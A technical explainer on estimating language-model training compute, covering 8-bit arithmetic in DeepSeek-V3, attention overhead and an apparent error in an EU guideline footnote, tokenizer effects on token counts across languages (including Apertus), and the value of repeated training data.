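Sparse models are harder to run efficiently than dense ones, because each chip performs many small multiplications and has to exchange tokens with the chips that hold other experts. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* reports that matrix multiplication took about 70% of the running time for Llama 3.1 405B but less than 50% for DeepSeek-V3. Without optimisation, exchanging tokens can take up to 60% of training time. DeepSeek made up for much of this inefficiency by overlapping communication with computation and by doing most of its multiplication in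 8-bit arithmetic, which Meta did not use for Llama's pretraining.

### Number formats

A chip stores a floating-point number in three parts: a sign, an exponent that sets the scale, and a fraction that gives the digits. DeepSeek's 8-bit format uses one bit for the sign, four for the exponent and three for the fraction. Three bits allow only eight steps between 1 and 2, so the chip rounds 1.3 to 1.25. BF16, the 16-bit format most common in training, has seven bits for the fraction and rounds 1.3 to about 1.297. The 8-bit format takes half the memory, and the H800 can multiply numbers in it twice as fast.

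Rounding errors can accumulate over thousands of additions. DeepSeek found that the H800 kept only about 14 bits when it added up products of 8-bit numbers, which caused errors of almost 2% in one test on matrices of random numbers. DeepSeek therefore moved the partial sums into 32-bit storage after every 128 products. It also rescaled the numbers in small groups, so that one very large value would not force the others towards zero. It kept formats with more bits for the most sensitive parts of the model, including attention, the router and the output layer.

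To test the method, DeepSeek trained two smaller models on about a trillion tokens each, once in 8-bit arithmetic and once in 16-bit. For each model, the prediction errors of the two versions differed by less than 0.25%, which DeepSeek considers within the normal variation between training runs. An 8-bit operation, used this carefully, seems to contribute about as much to training as a 16-bit one.

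This supports the convention of counting all operations equally. Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief*, from an industry body of large AI developers, recommends the convention on the grounds that the number of operations is the main driver of a model's abilities. The Commission requires it but gives no reason. The convention is also practical, because DeepSeek mixed formats within a single layer, and a count weighted by precision would need a separate tally for each format and an agreed way to convert between them.

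Under this convention, a FLOP total doesn't show how much chip time a run needs. At 40% utilisation, an H100 would take about 7 million hours to perform 10²⁵ operations in 16-bit arithmetic and half as long in 8-bit, so a developer who switches from 16-bit to 8-bit can reach the EU threshold with half the chip time. Nvidia's training software now supports 4-bit formats too. DeepSeek's tests don't establish that a 4-bit operation, or an 8-bit operation without DeepSeek's corrections, contributes as much to training as a 16-bit one. If either contributes less, two equal FLOP totals could represent different amounts of learning.

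The number format also affects any estimate based on chip hours, even though an operation counts the same in every format. DeepSeek-V3's 6PD result implies a utilisation of 17% against the H800's 8-bit peak and 35% against its 16-bit peak. Neither peak is quite right, because about 15% of the operations in DeepSeek's count used formats longer than 8 bits. A peak weighted for the mixture gives 22%. An outsider who knew that DeepSeek trained in 8-bit arithmetic and assumed 50% utilisation of the 8-bit peak would estimate 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, almost three times the 6PD result and just below the EU threshold.

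### When attention outweighs the parameters

At 4,096 tokens per passage, attention added 13% or so to DeepSeek-V3's compute. The proportion depends on the length of the passages, and the formula of Kaplan and colleagues shows how. In a standard dense model, the parameters number 12 × layers × width², and a forward pass takes two operations for each. Attention takes another 2 × layers × length × width operations per token. Dividing the second amount by the first gives

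**(2 × layers × length × width) ÷ (24 × layers × width²) = length ÷ (12 × width).**

The ratio is the same for training as a whole. For the three sizes of Llama 3.1, it gives the following results:

| Model | Width | Attention relative to 6PD at 8,192 tokens | Attention relative to 6PD at 131,072 tokens | Passage length at which attention adds 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4,096 | 0.17 | 2.7 | 14,700 |
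| Llama 3.1 70B | 8,192 | 0.08 | 1.3 | 29,500 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 16,384 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 59,000 |

Meta pretrained the largest model mainly on passages of 8,192 tokens, then increased the passage length to 131,072 tokens. For the smallest model, attention at the longer length would take 2.7 times as much computation as the entire 6PD estimate, so the total would be almost four times that estimate.

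These ratios are approximate. They assume a standard shape, but Llama 3.1 8B has more parameters than that shape implies, which reduces its ratio at 8,192 tokens from 0.17 to 0.13. Meta also blocked attention between unrelated documents in the same passage, so software that skips the blocked pairs does less computation than the passage length suggests. The ratios also depend on how attention is counted. Kaplan and colleagues' term corresponds to causal attention, while the fuller formula in *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* counts the whole grid of token pairs and gives a figure twice as large.

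DeepSeek-V3 deviates in the other direction. The ratio predicts that attention should add only 5% at 4,096 tokens, but the model's actual dimensions give about 14% when the embedding table is excluded. The difference arises because the model's 128 attention heads, which compare tokens in parallel, use vectors with a combined length almost three times the model's width. Estimating such a model's compute therefore requires the dimensions of its attention heads as well as its width.

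DeepSeek's own records show that training on longer passages took more chip time per token. After the main run, DeepSeek extended the passages to 32,000 tokens and then to 128,000, with 1,000 training steps at each length. Based on the batch sizes, these steps covered about 126 billion tokens, less than 1% of the pretraining text, but they took 119,000 chip hours, more than five times as many per token as the main run. By the same count as before, the operations per token rose to about 3.3 times the earlier level, so attention explains much of the slowdown but not all of it. The 6PD rule gives 2.8 × 10²² FLOP for this stage, while a count that includes attention gives about 10²³. Because the stage was so short, the difference is only about 2% of the total for the whole run.

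### Footnote 13

Under footnote 13 of the European Commission's guidelines, attention can safely be left out of the 6PD estimate if the number of parameters is "significantly larger" than one-twelfth of the passage length. Kaplan and colleagues instead compare the model's width with that figure, so the Commission appears to have written the number of parameters where it should have written the width.

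The most likely explanation is a drafting error. The footnote refers to "footnote 16" for support, but the annex ends with footnote 14, which cites Kaplan and colleagues.

As written, the condition excludes no realistic model. Llama 3.1 8B passes with passages of 131,072 tokens, although its width of 4,096 is well below one-twelfth of that length. A model with one billion parameters would fail the Commission's test only if its passages were longer than 12 billion tokens, which is almost as much text as some training sets contain.

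Replacing "parameters" with "width" would make the condition meaningful, but "significantly larger" would still be vague. When the width is one-twelfth of the passage length, attention takes as much computation as the parameters do, so the accuracy of 6PD depends on how much larger the width is. The Commission's 30% margin allows a more precise test. Attention adds 30% when the passage length is 3.6 times the width, so a developer of a standard dense model can use 6PD up to that length if the estimate omits nothing else. The last column of the table gives this limit for each size of Llama 3.1. The Frontier Model Forum accepts approximations that together change the total by less than 5%, which lowers the limit to 0.6 times the width, or about 2,500 tokens for Llama 3.1 8B.

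The faulty footnote doesn't excuse an inaccurate estimate, because the 30% rule applies whichever method a developer uses. But a developer who relied on the footnote in good faith could underreport compute, and the error would always be in that direction. The effect is small when long passages make up a small share of training, as with DeepSeek-V3, but it could be large in the reinforcement learning of models that write out long chains of reasoning, where passages often run to 16,000 or 64,000 tokens. According to *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core*, attention accounts for 69% of all operations at 64,000 tokens, so a 6PD estimate would cover less than a third of them.

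### Other designs

Some newer designs keep full attention in only a few layers and use mechanisms that need less computation in the rest. One such mechanism, Mamba, carries forward a fixed-size summary of the earlier text instead of comparing each token with all the others. Nvidia's Nemotron-3 models combine Mamba layers, attention layers and experts. In these hybrids, P is still the number of active parameters, but Kaplan and colleagues' ratio overstates the missing term because it assumes full attention in every layer. If only one layer in eight used full attention, the ratio of 2.7 for a width of 4,096 and passages of 131,072 tokens would fall to about 0.33. The Mamba layers would add a smaller amount that does not grow with passage length. 6PD is often a better approximation for these models than for standard ones.

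Looped models, also called recurrent-depth models, do more computation per token than their parameter count suggests, whereas mixtures of experts do less. A looped model passes each token through the same block of layers several times, so it uses each parameter in the block more than once. Kaplan and colleagues trained an early looped design, the Universal Transformer, for comparison with their main models. If a model with one billion parameters ran its whole network eight times per token, training would take 48 billion operations per token, not the 6 billion that the rule predicts.

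The factor of six can also be wrong for looped models. To save memory, developers may run the backward pass through only the last few loops. With eight loops forward and four backward, the example would take 16 billion operations for each pass, or 32 billion in all. Epoch AI accordingly applies its assumption that a backward pass takes twice as many operations as a forward pass only to dense models without recurrence. Estimating compute for a looped model requires the average number of loops in each direction, especially if the developer varied the number during training.

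For text diffusion models, D can mean either the tokens processed or the tokens predicted. A typical model of this kind learns to restore tokens that the training program has hidden at random, rather than to predict the next token. It processes every token in a passage but learns to predict only the hidden ones. If the program hides half of them on average, a run that processes 2 trillion tokens predicts only 1 trillion. Compute depends on the number processed, so 6PD works if D means tokens processed, but gives half the true amount if a developer reports only the tokens predicted. Attention also takes twice as much compute as in an ordinary language model of the same shape, because each token draws on those after it as well as those before it, so the model needs the full attention matrix rather than half of it.

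## How much text a token holds: tokenizers and the language mix of Apertus

Apertus, an open language model that Swiss universities released in September 2025, was trained on 15 trillion tokens, almost as many as the 15.6 trillion used for Llama 3.1 405B. The two totals represent different amounts of text because the developers used different tokenizers and very different mixes of languages. A token can hold anything from a long English word to a third of a Japanese character. This also affects training compute, because the 6PD rule assigns the same number of operations to every token, however little text it holds.

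### How byte-pair encoding builds a vocabulary

A computer stores text as bytes. In UTF-8, the standard encoding on the web, an unaccented Latin letter takes one byte, a Cyrillic or Arabic letter takes two, and a Chinese character usually takes three. Most developers of language models build their tokenizers with byte-pair encoding, which starts from the 256 possible bytes and joins them into longer pieces.

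The program counts how often each pair of neighbouring tokens occurs in a sample of text and adds the most frequent pair to the vocabulary as a new token. It then replaces the pair with that token throughout the sample and counts again, stopping when the vocabulary reaches the size the developer has chosen. Most versions split the sample into words first, so a token never spans more than one word.

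Suppose the sample contains "the" five times, "then" twice and "hen" once. The most frequent pair is "h" and "e", which occurs eight times, so the first new token is "he". The pair "t" and "he" now occurs seven times and becomes "the". A third merge joins "the" and "n" into "then". The sample began as 26 one-letter tokens and is now nine, because each "the" and "then" is a single token and the rarer "hen" takes two.

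The tokenizer applies the same merges to any other text. Strings that were common in the sample become long tokens, while text unlike the sample breaks into short ones, at worst single bytes. *Language Model Tokenizers Introduce Unfairness Between Languages* (Petrov, La Malfa and colleagues, 2023) reports that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, has a single token for "rawdownloadcloneembedreportprint" but uses six for the four-letter Bulgarian word for "why". GPT-4's tokenizer still splits more than 65% of kanji, the Chinese characters in Japanese writing, into three tokens each.

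### New tokenizers at Meta and Anthropic

Meta replaced its tokenizer between Llama 2 and Llama 3. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, the average token in a sample of English grew from 3.17 to 3.94 characters. Each token therefore holds 24% more text on average, and the same English text becomes about 20% fewer tokens. If Llama 3.1 405B's 15.6 trillion training tokens were all English like the sample, Llama 2's tokenizer would have split the same text into 19.4 trillion tokens.

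The compute changes in proportion. Dividing the 6PD rule by the size of the text in bytes gives

**Training compute per byte ≈ 6 × P ÷ bytes per token**

Nearly all characters in English text take one byte, so Llama 3.1 405B needed about 620 billion operations per byte of English. With the old tokenizer it would have needed 770 billion, and training on the same text would have taken 4.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP instead of 3.8 × 10²⁵.

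Enlarging the vocabulary reduces estimated compute per byte less in smaller models, because the added entries make up a larger share of their parameters. Meta went from 32,000 entries to 128,000. In Llama 3.1 8B, which has a width of 4,096, the extra 96,000 entries add about 390 million parameters to the embedding table and as many again to the output layer. Without them the model would have had roughly 7.2 billion parameters. The parameter count P rose by 11% while the token count D for the same text fell by 20%, so the 6PD estimate per byte fell by only about 11%. In the 405B model, the same entries add less than 1% to P.

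Anthropic went in the opposite direction with Claude Opus 4.7, released in April 2026. Anthropic estimates that the new tokenizer turns the same input into 1.0 to 1.35 times as many tokens as that of Opus 4.6, depending on the type of content. The software developer Simon Willison (2026), in *Claude Token Counter, now with model comparisons*, found a larger increase for Opus 4.7's system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before a conversation. The old tokenizer produced 5,039 tokens and the new one 7,335, or 1.46 times as many. For a 30-page PDF, the ratio was only 1.08, though that count may include images of the pages as well as their text.

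In another user's test, summarised by daily.dev, the ratio was 1.29 to 1.47 for English and code and 1.01 for Chinese, Japanese and Korean. These samples are small, but they all indicate that no single factor converts old token counts into new ones. A corpus of 10 trillion old tokens would become 10 to 13.5 trillion new tokens under Anthropic's range, or 14.6 trillion at the system prompt's ratio. Training compute per byte would rise by the same factor for a model with the same number of active parameters. Anthropic does not publish the parameter or training token counts of these models, so the effect on their actual training is unknown.

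Anthropic says the new tokenizer improves how the model processes text. With shorter tokens, the model does more computation on each piece of text, so they are not necessarily wasteful. But a reader who saw only the two token totals might conclude that the newer model had more data.

### The same sentences in different languages

Petrov and colleagues compared languages using FLORES-200, about 2,000 sentences from Wikipedia that human translators put into 200 languages. They divided the number of tokens in each translation by the number in the English version and called this ratio a premium. With GPT-4's tokenizer, the premium was about 1.5 for Portuguese, 3 for Arabic and 15 for Shan, a language of Myanmar.

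Tokenizers for multilingual models have smaller gaps between languages. NLLB, a translation model for the same 200 languages, has a premium of 1.94 for Shan. The table also gives each translation's length in UTF-8 bytes relative to English. Dividing this byte ratio by the token ratio shows how much shorter a token is than in English. The last column applies the result to an illustrative English token of 4.5 bytes.

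| Language | Bytes relative to English | Tokens relative to English, GPT-4 | Tokens relative to English, NLLB | Bytes per GPT-4 token, if English has 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 1.19 | 1.64 | 1.25 | 3.3 |
| Chinese (simplified) | 0.93 | 1.91 | 1.11 | 2.2 |
| Bulgarian | 1.89 | 2.64 | 1.31 | 3.2 |
| Arabic | 1.60 | 3.04 | 1.40 | 2.4 |
| Shan | 3.94 | 15.05 | 1.94 | 1.2 |

Bytes per token alone would be misleading for comparing how much text a token holds in different languages. Bulgarian and Italian tokens hold about the same number of bytes, but Cyrillic letters take two bytes each, so a Bulgarian token holds much less of a sentence.

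OpenAI has since improved its tokenizer. *The Algorithmic Unconscious* (2026) found a premium of 1.62 for Arabic with GPT-4.1, about half the earlier figure. That test used ten short sentences, so it is better evidence that the premium fell than of how much it fell.

A language's small share of the sample only partly explains its premium. *Explaining and Mitigating Crosslingual Tokenizer Inequities* describes an experiment with about 7,000 tokenizers for 97 languages, in which premiums still differed even though each tokenizer was built from text in one language only. The premiums depended on vocabulary size and on how the program split text before merging, but not on how closely the sample resembled the test text. Choosing a suitable vocabulary size for each language reduced the differences, but giving every language the same larger vocabulary did not remove them.

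Measuring text in bytes avoids the choice of tokenizer, but languages need different numbers of bytes for the same content. Arnett, Chang and Bergen (2024), in *A Bit of a Problem*, calculated these ratios, called byte premiums, for 1,155 languages from parallel texts, including the Bible and a large collection of matched sentences. Hindi takes 2.37 times as many bytes as English, Georgian 4.34 times and Burmese 5.10 times. By this measure, one gigabyte of Georgian holds about as much content as 230 megabytes of English.

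The byte premium depends on how many bytes each character takes and how many characters a text needs. For Chinese, these cancel out because most characters take three bytes, but a translation has only about a third as many characters as the English. Georgian characters also take three bytes, but a Georgian translation isn't similarly shorter.

People write Serbian in both Cyrillic and Latin letters, so the effect of script on token counts can be measured separately from the effect of language. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) compared identical Serbian text in the two scripts, using the tokenizer of Google's Gemma 3. The Cyrillic version took about 15% more tokens. The difference in bytes would be much greater, since nearly every Cyrillic letter takes two bytes and most letters in the Latin version take one.

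These premiums are approximate. The premium for Burmese is 5.10 on Arnett and colleagues' matched sentences and 3.51 on FLORES-200, which Petrov and colleagues used. For Shan, the corresponding figures are 2.82 and 3.94. Arnett and colleagues also list 1.97 for Irish, which seems too high for a language in the Latin alphabet, given that Welsh is at 1.03. Badly matched sentence pairs are a likely cause. The values from the two collections correlate strongly across languages, at 0.92, so the ranking is more reliable than any single value.

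### One data set, three language shares

In a hypothetical example, a developer collects 80 gigabytes of English and 20 gigabytes of another language, whose script needs three times as many bytes for the same content. The tokenizer averages 4.5 bytes per token in English and 1.5 in the other language.

By bytes, the other language makes up 20% of the data. In tokens, the English comes to

80 billion ÷ 4.5 = 17.8 billion

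and the other language to

20 billion ÷ 1.5 = 13.3 billion,

so the other language has a share of 43%. To compare content, the developer can divide the 20 gigabytes by three, which gives 6.7 gigabytes of English-equivalent text, or 8% of the adjusted total. If the developer trains on everything once, about 43% of the compute goes on 8% of the content.

The example's ratio of nine times as many tokens as English for the same content is realistic, since Petrov and colleagues measured 11.7 times as many for Burmese with GPT-4's tokenizer. The next table uses their measured ratios instead of the assumed ones and keeps the amounts at 80 and 20 gigabytes.

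| Other language | Share by bytes | Share by tokens, GPT-4 | Share by tokens, NLLB | Share by content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 20% | 26% | 21% | 17% |
| Chinese (simplified) | 20% | 34% | 23% | 21% |
| Bulgarian | 20% | 26% | 15% | 12% |
| Arabic | 20% | 32% | 18% | 14% |
| Shan | 20% | 49% | 11% | 6% |

All five languages have a larger share by tokens than by bytes with GPT-4's tokenizer, but three of them have a smaller share by tokens with NLLB's. A developer could therefore raise or lower a language's reported share just by changing the tokenizer.

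Content seems the fairest of the three measures, but the evidence that it predicts what a model learns is weak. Arnett and colleagues tested this on ten multilingual models from three families, with benchmarks in 22 languages. Each language's share of the training data predicted scores slightly better when divided by the language's byte premium, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.13). As they point out, many other things affect a model's scores, so the test may have been too small to detect a real advantage.

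### The data behind Apertus

Most developers publish too little about their training data for anyone to work out the share of each language. Apertus is an exception. Its developers, mainly at EPFL, ETH Zurich and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre, released two models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, and the scripts for rebuilding the training data. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele et al., 2025) describes 15 trillion tokens of text from 1,811 languages, with about 40% of the data "allocated to non-English content".

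They chose the tokenizer partly for its treatment of different languages. They compared those of Llama 3.1, Mistral-Nemo, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 on translated sentences in 55 languages, and summarised the inequality with a Gini coefficient, which economists use for incomes. For n languages with costs c₁ to cₙ in rising order, where the cost is the average number of tokens per sentence, the formula is

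**Gini = (1/n) × [n + 1 − 2 × Σ(n + 1 − i)cᵢ ÷ Σcᵢ]**

The coefficient is 0 if every language needs the same number of tokens for the same content. If there are two languages and one needs three times as many tokens as the other, it is 0.25. Mistral-Nemo's tokenizer had the lowest coefficient. It also matched Gemma 2's on tokens per word with a vocabulary about half the size (131,072 entries), so Hernández-Cano and colleagues adopted it with small changes. *TokEval* (2026) reports tokenizer experiments for the successor, Apertus 2, and offers tools for measuring such inequality in 31 languages.

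The 40% figure has no stated unit, but the published data mixture suggests that it is a share of tokens. Training had five stages, and a table lists the tokens available from each source in each stage. In the first, FineWeb-2, a multilingual collection of web pages, supplied 3.6 of 8.6 trillion tokens, or 41%. Its share had fallen to 33% by the last stage, as the developers added more mathematics and code and switched to a stricter selection of web pages. If they drew on the sources in proportion to size, weighting the stages by length gives about 39% for the whole run of the 70B model, or 41% without code and mathematics, and both would round to the published figure.

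The non-English share would be lower if measured by content. If non-English text took 1.5 times as many tokens as English for the same content (again only an illustration), its 41% of the natural-language tokens would hold about 31% of the content.

Hernández-Cano and colleagues report each language's share of FineWeb-2 by document. Russian has the largest share at 13.3%, followed by Mandarin Chinese at 12.7% and German at 9.4%. Together with Spanish, Japanese and French, they make up almost 60% of the documents. Hindi has 0.45%. The list covers 40 languages, and the more than 1,700 others together make up 2.4%. Since FineWeb-2 supplied about two-fifths of the training tokens, those other languages probably account for about 1% of all training tokens. This estimate applies document shares to tokens, so it would be wrong if documents in rare languages are unusually long or short. The count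 of 1,811 languages measures the breadth of the training data and gives little indication of how much text the model was trained on in most of them.

Some of the token totals are hard to reconcile. One table lists FineWeb-2 at 45 trillion tokens after the removal of websites that opted out of AI training. The mixture table lists a selection that kept about a third of the documents, but its total is only 3.6 trillion tokens, while a third of 45 trillion would be 15 trillion. Two tokenizers might differ by tens of percent over such a mix of languages, but hardly by a factor of four.

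The 15 trillion tokens also include about 0.3 trillion that the model processed without learning to predict them. The developers masked these tokens to make the model less likely to memorise passages word for word. The masked tokens still count towards D.

For the 70B model, 6PD gives 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The developers added up the operations layer by layer and got 6.74 × 10²⁴. Their script counts every pair of tokens in attention; counting only causal pairs would give about 6.5 × 10²⁴. All three figures are below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. Text in languages other than English made up 39% of tokens and so accounted for some 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

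### Published shares in four models

OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba describe the languages in their models' training data in other ways.

| Model | Tokens | Published figure for languages other than English | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 300 billion | 7% | Words |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 15.6 trillion | 8% | Tokens |
| Qwen3 | 36 trillion | 119 languages and dialects, no overall share | Number of languages |
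| Apertus | 15 trillion | About 40%; individual languages within FineWeb-2 listed separately | Probably tokens; documents for individual languages |

The English shares of GPT-3's and Llama 3.1's training data are almost equal as reported, but the two figures are not comparable. Brown and colleagues report that 93% of GPT-3's data was English by word count. GPT-3 uses GPT-2's tokenizer, for which Petrov and colleagues measured premiums of 2.00 for French and 2.14 for German. If GPT-3's other languages took twice as many tokens on average, their 7% share by words would be about 13% by tokens. Words are also harder to count in languages such as Chinese and Thai, which do not put spaces between them.

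Meta's 8% for multilingual text is a share of all tokens, including code and mathematics. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* gives 17% for code and 25% for mathematics and reasoning. Without these, the share of non-English text is about 14% for Llama and 41% for Apertus, which is about three times as large. The published figures, 8% and 40%, differ by a factor of five.

Qwen3, from the Chinese company Alibaba, can't be placed on the same scale. Its developers name the languages and give the total of 36 trillion tokens, but they don't say how those tokens are divided among the languages.

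### How text in one language helps with another

A language's share of the training data, in whatever unit, doesn't measure what a model learns about that language from text in others. *ATLAS* (Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues, 2025) studied this in 774 training experiments, which it describes as the largest study of multilingual scaling to date. The experiments used web text in more than 400 languages and models with 10 million to 8 billion parameters. About 280 models were trained on one language, 240 on two, and 120 on larger mixtures. In another 130 experiments, a multilingual model was trained further on one language. The tests covered 48 languages and used a measure of prediction error that adjusts for the vocabulary.

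Longpre and colleagues adapted the usual scaling equation to several languages by replacing the token count with an effective amount of data:

**Effective data = tokens in the target language + weighted tokens in up to three related or common languages + weighted tokens in all the others**

The experiments determine the weights. A weight of 0.2 would mean that five tokens in another language count as one in the target language. A further adjustment discounts repeated text.

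They then predicted the errors of models they had not used to fit the formulas. R² measures how accurate these predictions are. A score of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than always guessing the average, and a negative score is worse than that. For new mixtures of languages, the full formula scored 0.82, while the standard formula, which counts only tokens in the target language, scored 0.61. For the largest models, the full formula scored 0.89 and the standard one −0.99. In a multilingual model, then, the token count for one language predicts performance in that language poorly unless the rest of the mixture is also known.

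To measure how much particular languages help each other, the researchers trained models with 2 billion parameters on two languages in equal parts. They recorded how many tokens each model needed to match a model trained on 42 billion tokens of the target language alone. A score of 0 means that the bilingual model needed 84 billion tokens, half of them in the target language, so the other language neither helped nor hurt. A score of 1 would mean that it needed only 42 billion tokens in total, so the other language was as useful as the target language itself. Negative scores mean that the other language interfered. The researchers measured 80 pairs directly and estimated the rest of the 1,444 pairs from other training results.

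Related languages helped each other most, as with Spanish, Catalan and Portuguese, or Swedish and Norwegian. English was among the five most helpful languages for 19 of 30 targets, and French for 16. A shared script mattered even more than a shared language family. Pairs with the same script scored −0.23 on average and pairs with different scripts −0.39, so interference was common in both groups. The benefit was not mutual in general, since across all pairs the score in one direction did not predict the score in the other.

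The experiments set each language's share of the mixture by token count, using one tokenizer with 64,000 entries. A language that needs more tokens per sentence can therefore supply half the tokens but less than half the content, and may seem less helpful than it would if the researchers had matched the content. The strong effect of script could come partly from this, as well as from the vocabulary that languages with the same script share.

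### The compute needed to add languages

When a model of fixed size has to learn more languages, its error in each tends to rise. Longpre and colleagues estimated how much larger the model and the data must be to prevent this. If the number of languages grows by a factor of r, the formula is

**New training compute = old training compute × r⁰·⁹⁷**

Doubling the number of languages therefore takes about 1.96 times the compute. Quadrupling it takes 1.4 times the parameters and 2.74 times the total tokens, or about 3.84 times the compute. The data for each language can then shrink by 32%, because text in the other languages partly compensates for the reduction.

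If the starting point is a single language, this implies that a model for four languages takes only about 4% less compute than four separate models, because the extra compute for the larger model offsets most of what the languages gain from one another. The advantage of the combined model is that one set of parameters serves all four languages and each language needs less text, which matters when text is scarce.

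The formula assumes equal numbers of tokens per language and ignores repetition, so it does not describe Apertus, whose data includes almost thirty times as many documents in Russian as in Hindi. It also cannot be used to estimate how much of the model's compute came from covering so many languages, since Apertus's developers did not try to keep performance equal across all 1,811.

Longpre and colleagues found that models trained on one language needed more compute to reach the same error with a multilingual vocabulary than with a vocabulary for that language alone. The difference was largest for English.

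A developer who wants a model for one language can also start from an existing multilingual model. In the experiments, this gave better results than training from scratch up to a point between 144 and 283 billion tokens, depending on the language, after which training from scratch was better. The token count for such a model can also mislead, because it may cover only the added training and omit the tokens the original model was trained on.

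### Byte-level and multi-word tokenizers

Some models have no learned vocabulary. Google's ByT5 treats each UTF-8 byte as a token, and Google's CANINE does the same with each character. Measurements by Petrov and colleagues show that much of the disparity between languages remains under these designs. For ByT5, the premium ranges from 0.87 for Yue Chinese to 3.94 for Shan, which is narrower than the range for GPT-4 but far from parity. *The Tokenizer Tax Across 25 European Languages* (2026), however, describes these designs as removing the disparity while making sequences longer.

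The longer sequences raise both the token count and the compute estimate. At 3.94 bytes per token, 15.6 trillion tokens of English are about 61 trillion bytes. For a byte-level model with 405 billion parameters, the same text would be 61 trillion tokens, and the 6PD estimate of compute would be 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, almost four times that of Llama 3.1 405B.

Newer byte-level designs avoid most of this cost by grouping bytes inside the model. In H-Net, which Hwang, Wang and Gu introduced in 2025, a small outer network reads the bytes and learns where to divide them into chunks, and a larger inner network processes only the chunks. "Tokens seen" could then mean either bytes or chunks, and no single D works in the 6PD rule. Take an outer network of 100 million parameters, an inner one of 1 billion and chunks of 4.5 bytes, all illustrative. Leaving out attention, the operations per byte are

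6 × 100 million + 6 × 1 billion ÷ 4.5 = 1.9 billion.

Applying 6PD to all 1.1 billion parameters gives 6.6 billion FLOP per byte if bytes count as tokens, which is more than three times the correct figure. If chunks count as tokens, it gives 1.5 billion, about a quarter too low. The chunk boundaries also shift as the model learns, so the number of chunks in the same text can change during training.

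Multi-word tokenizers reduce the token count. *The Invisible Language Tax* (2026), a study of French and regional languages, cites two of them, SuperBPE and SupraTok. SuperBPE, which Liu and colleagues published in 2025, first runs ordinary byte-pair encoding (BPE) within words and then allows merges across spaces, so a phrase such as "by the way" can become one token. Liu and colleagues report up to 33% fewer tokens than ordinary BPE with a vocabulary of 200,000. *The Indic Token Tax in 2026* (2026) cites a multi-word tokenizer by Sam that covers 204 languages and, according to its title, produces fewer tokens than GPT-4o's even on English.

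At the full 33% reduction, text that took up 10 trillion tokens takes up 6.7 trillion. For a model with the same number of parameters, the 6PD estimate of training compute falls by a third. The ratio of tokens to parameters falls too, so the model looks less thoroughly trained than one that processed the same text as 10 trillion tokens.

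## Repeated data: a model trained on 61 billion tokens 164 times

Developers can raise a token count without adding any text by training on the same text more than once. The European Commission's annex includes an extreme case in Model G, a language model with 2.6 billion parameters that was trained for 164 epochs, or full passes, on a set of 61 billion tokens. The annex records the total as about 10 trillion tokens and 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP. It gives similar figures for Model F, with 2.5 billion parameters and 12 trillion tokens, but does not state how many of those tokens were unique.

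Repeated tokens count in full in the 6PD rule, so Epoch AI multiplies by the number of epochs. For Model G, one pass took

6 × 2.6 billion × 61 billion = 9.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP,

and 164 passes took about 1.6 × 10²³. A single pass would have left the model a hundred times below 10²³ FLOP, the Commission's indicative threshold for general-purpose models. What the model could learn also depended on the number of unique tokens. The usual scaling equations ignore this. According to *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026), they do not distinguish a budget of fresh tokens from an equal budget made up partly of repeats.

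### The chatbot behind Model G

The Commission does not name Model G, but the model's figures match those of Meena, a Google chatbot. *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues, 2020) gives the same 2.6 billion parameters, 61 billion tokens, 164 epochs and total of about 10 trillion tokens. The text came from public social media conversations. Each training example paired a message with up to seven earlier messages from the same conversation.

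The 10 trillion figure is an estimate from the speed of training. Google trained Meena for 30 days at a speed that Adiwardana and colleagues give as over 4 million tokens per second, and 10 trillion divided by 61 billion gives the 164 epochs. The speed seems to have been calculated as if every example were full, since 2,048 processor cores, each handling eight examples of up to 256 tokens in a step of about one second, would process 4.2 million tokens per second. But 61 billion tokens spread over 867 million examples is an average of only 70 tokens per example. Unless the software packed short examples together, most of the 10 trillion tokens were padding, and the number of passes was closer to 50. On this reading, the 61 billion tokens also contain repeats, since one message can appear in several examples.

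Padding still takes computation, so it does not lower the FLOP figure. Meena's design does lower it, because each token passes through only part of the model, as with T5. One encoder block reads the earlier messages and 13 decoder blocks produce the reply, so 6PD gives too high a result. *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* reports 1.12 × 10²³ FLOP for Meena, based on a measured speed of 42.3 × 10¹² FLOP per second on each of 1,024 chips. This total is about a quarter below the Commission's figure, within the 30% margin and still above the threshold.

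Meena also overfit, which is the main danger of repeating data. An overfitting model gets better at predicting its training text but worse at predicting other text. Adiwardana and colleagues were surprised that a model of this size could overfit 61 billion tokens. They countered the overfitting with dropout, which randomly switches off 10% of certain values at each training step.

### What a repeated token is worth

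The standard estimate comes from Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*. They trained more than 400 models with 10 million to 9 billion parameters, on up to 900 billion tokens and for up to 1,500 epochs. In one set of runs, they kept the model and the total number of tokens seen the same and varied the number of unique tokens. A model with 8.7 billion parameters, trained for four epochs on 44 billion tokens, finished with a loss (average prediction error on held-out text) only 0.5% higher than the same model trained once on 178 billion. For a smaller model, scores on 19 language tasks did not differ significantly when data was repeated for up to about four epochs. Further repetition helped less and less, and in runs of 44 epochs the loss began to rise partway through training.

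Muennighoff and colleagues assumed that each pass over a text is worth a fixed fraction of the pass before it. Their results put the fraction at about 94%, so a second pass is worth 0.94 of a fresh one, a third 0.88, and so on. The sum of these values is approximately

**Effective data = U + U × R\* × (1 − e^(−R/R\*))**

where U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of repeats (epochs minus one) and R\* is a constant, which they estimated at 15.4. For four epochs, R is 3, and the effective data is

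U × [1 + 15.4 × (1 − e^(−3/15.4))] = 3.7 × U.

Four passes are therefore equivalent to about one pass over 3.7 times as much unique data. No matter how many more passes are made, the effective data never exceeds 1 + R\*, or 16.4, times the unique tokens.

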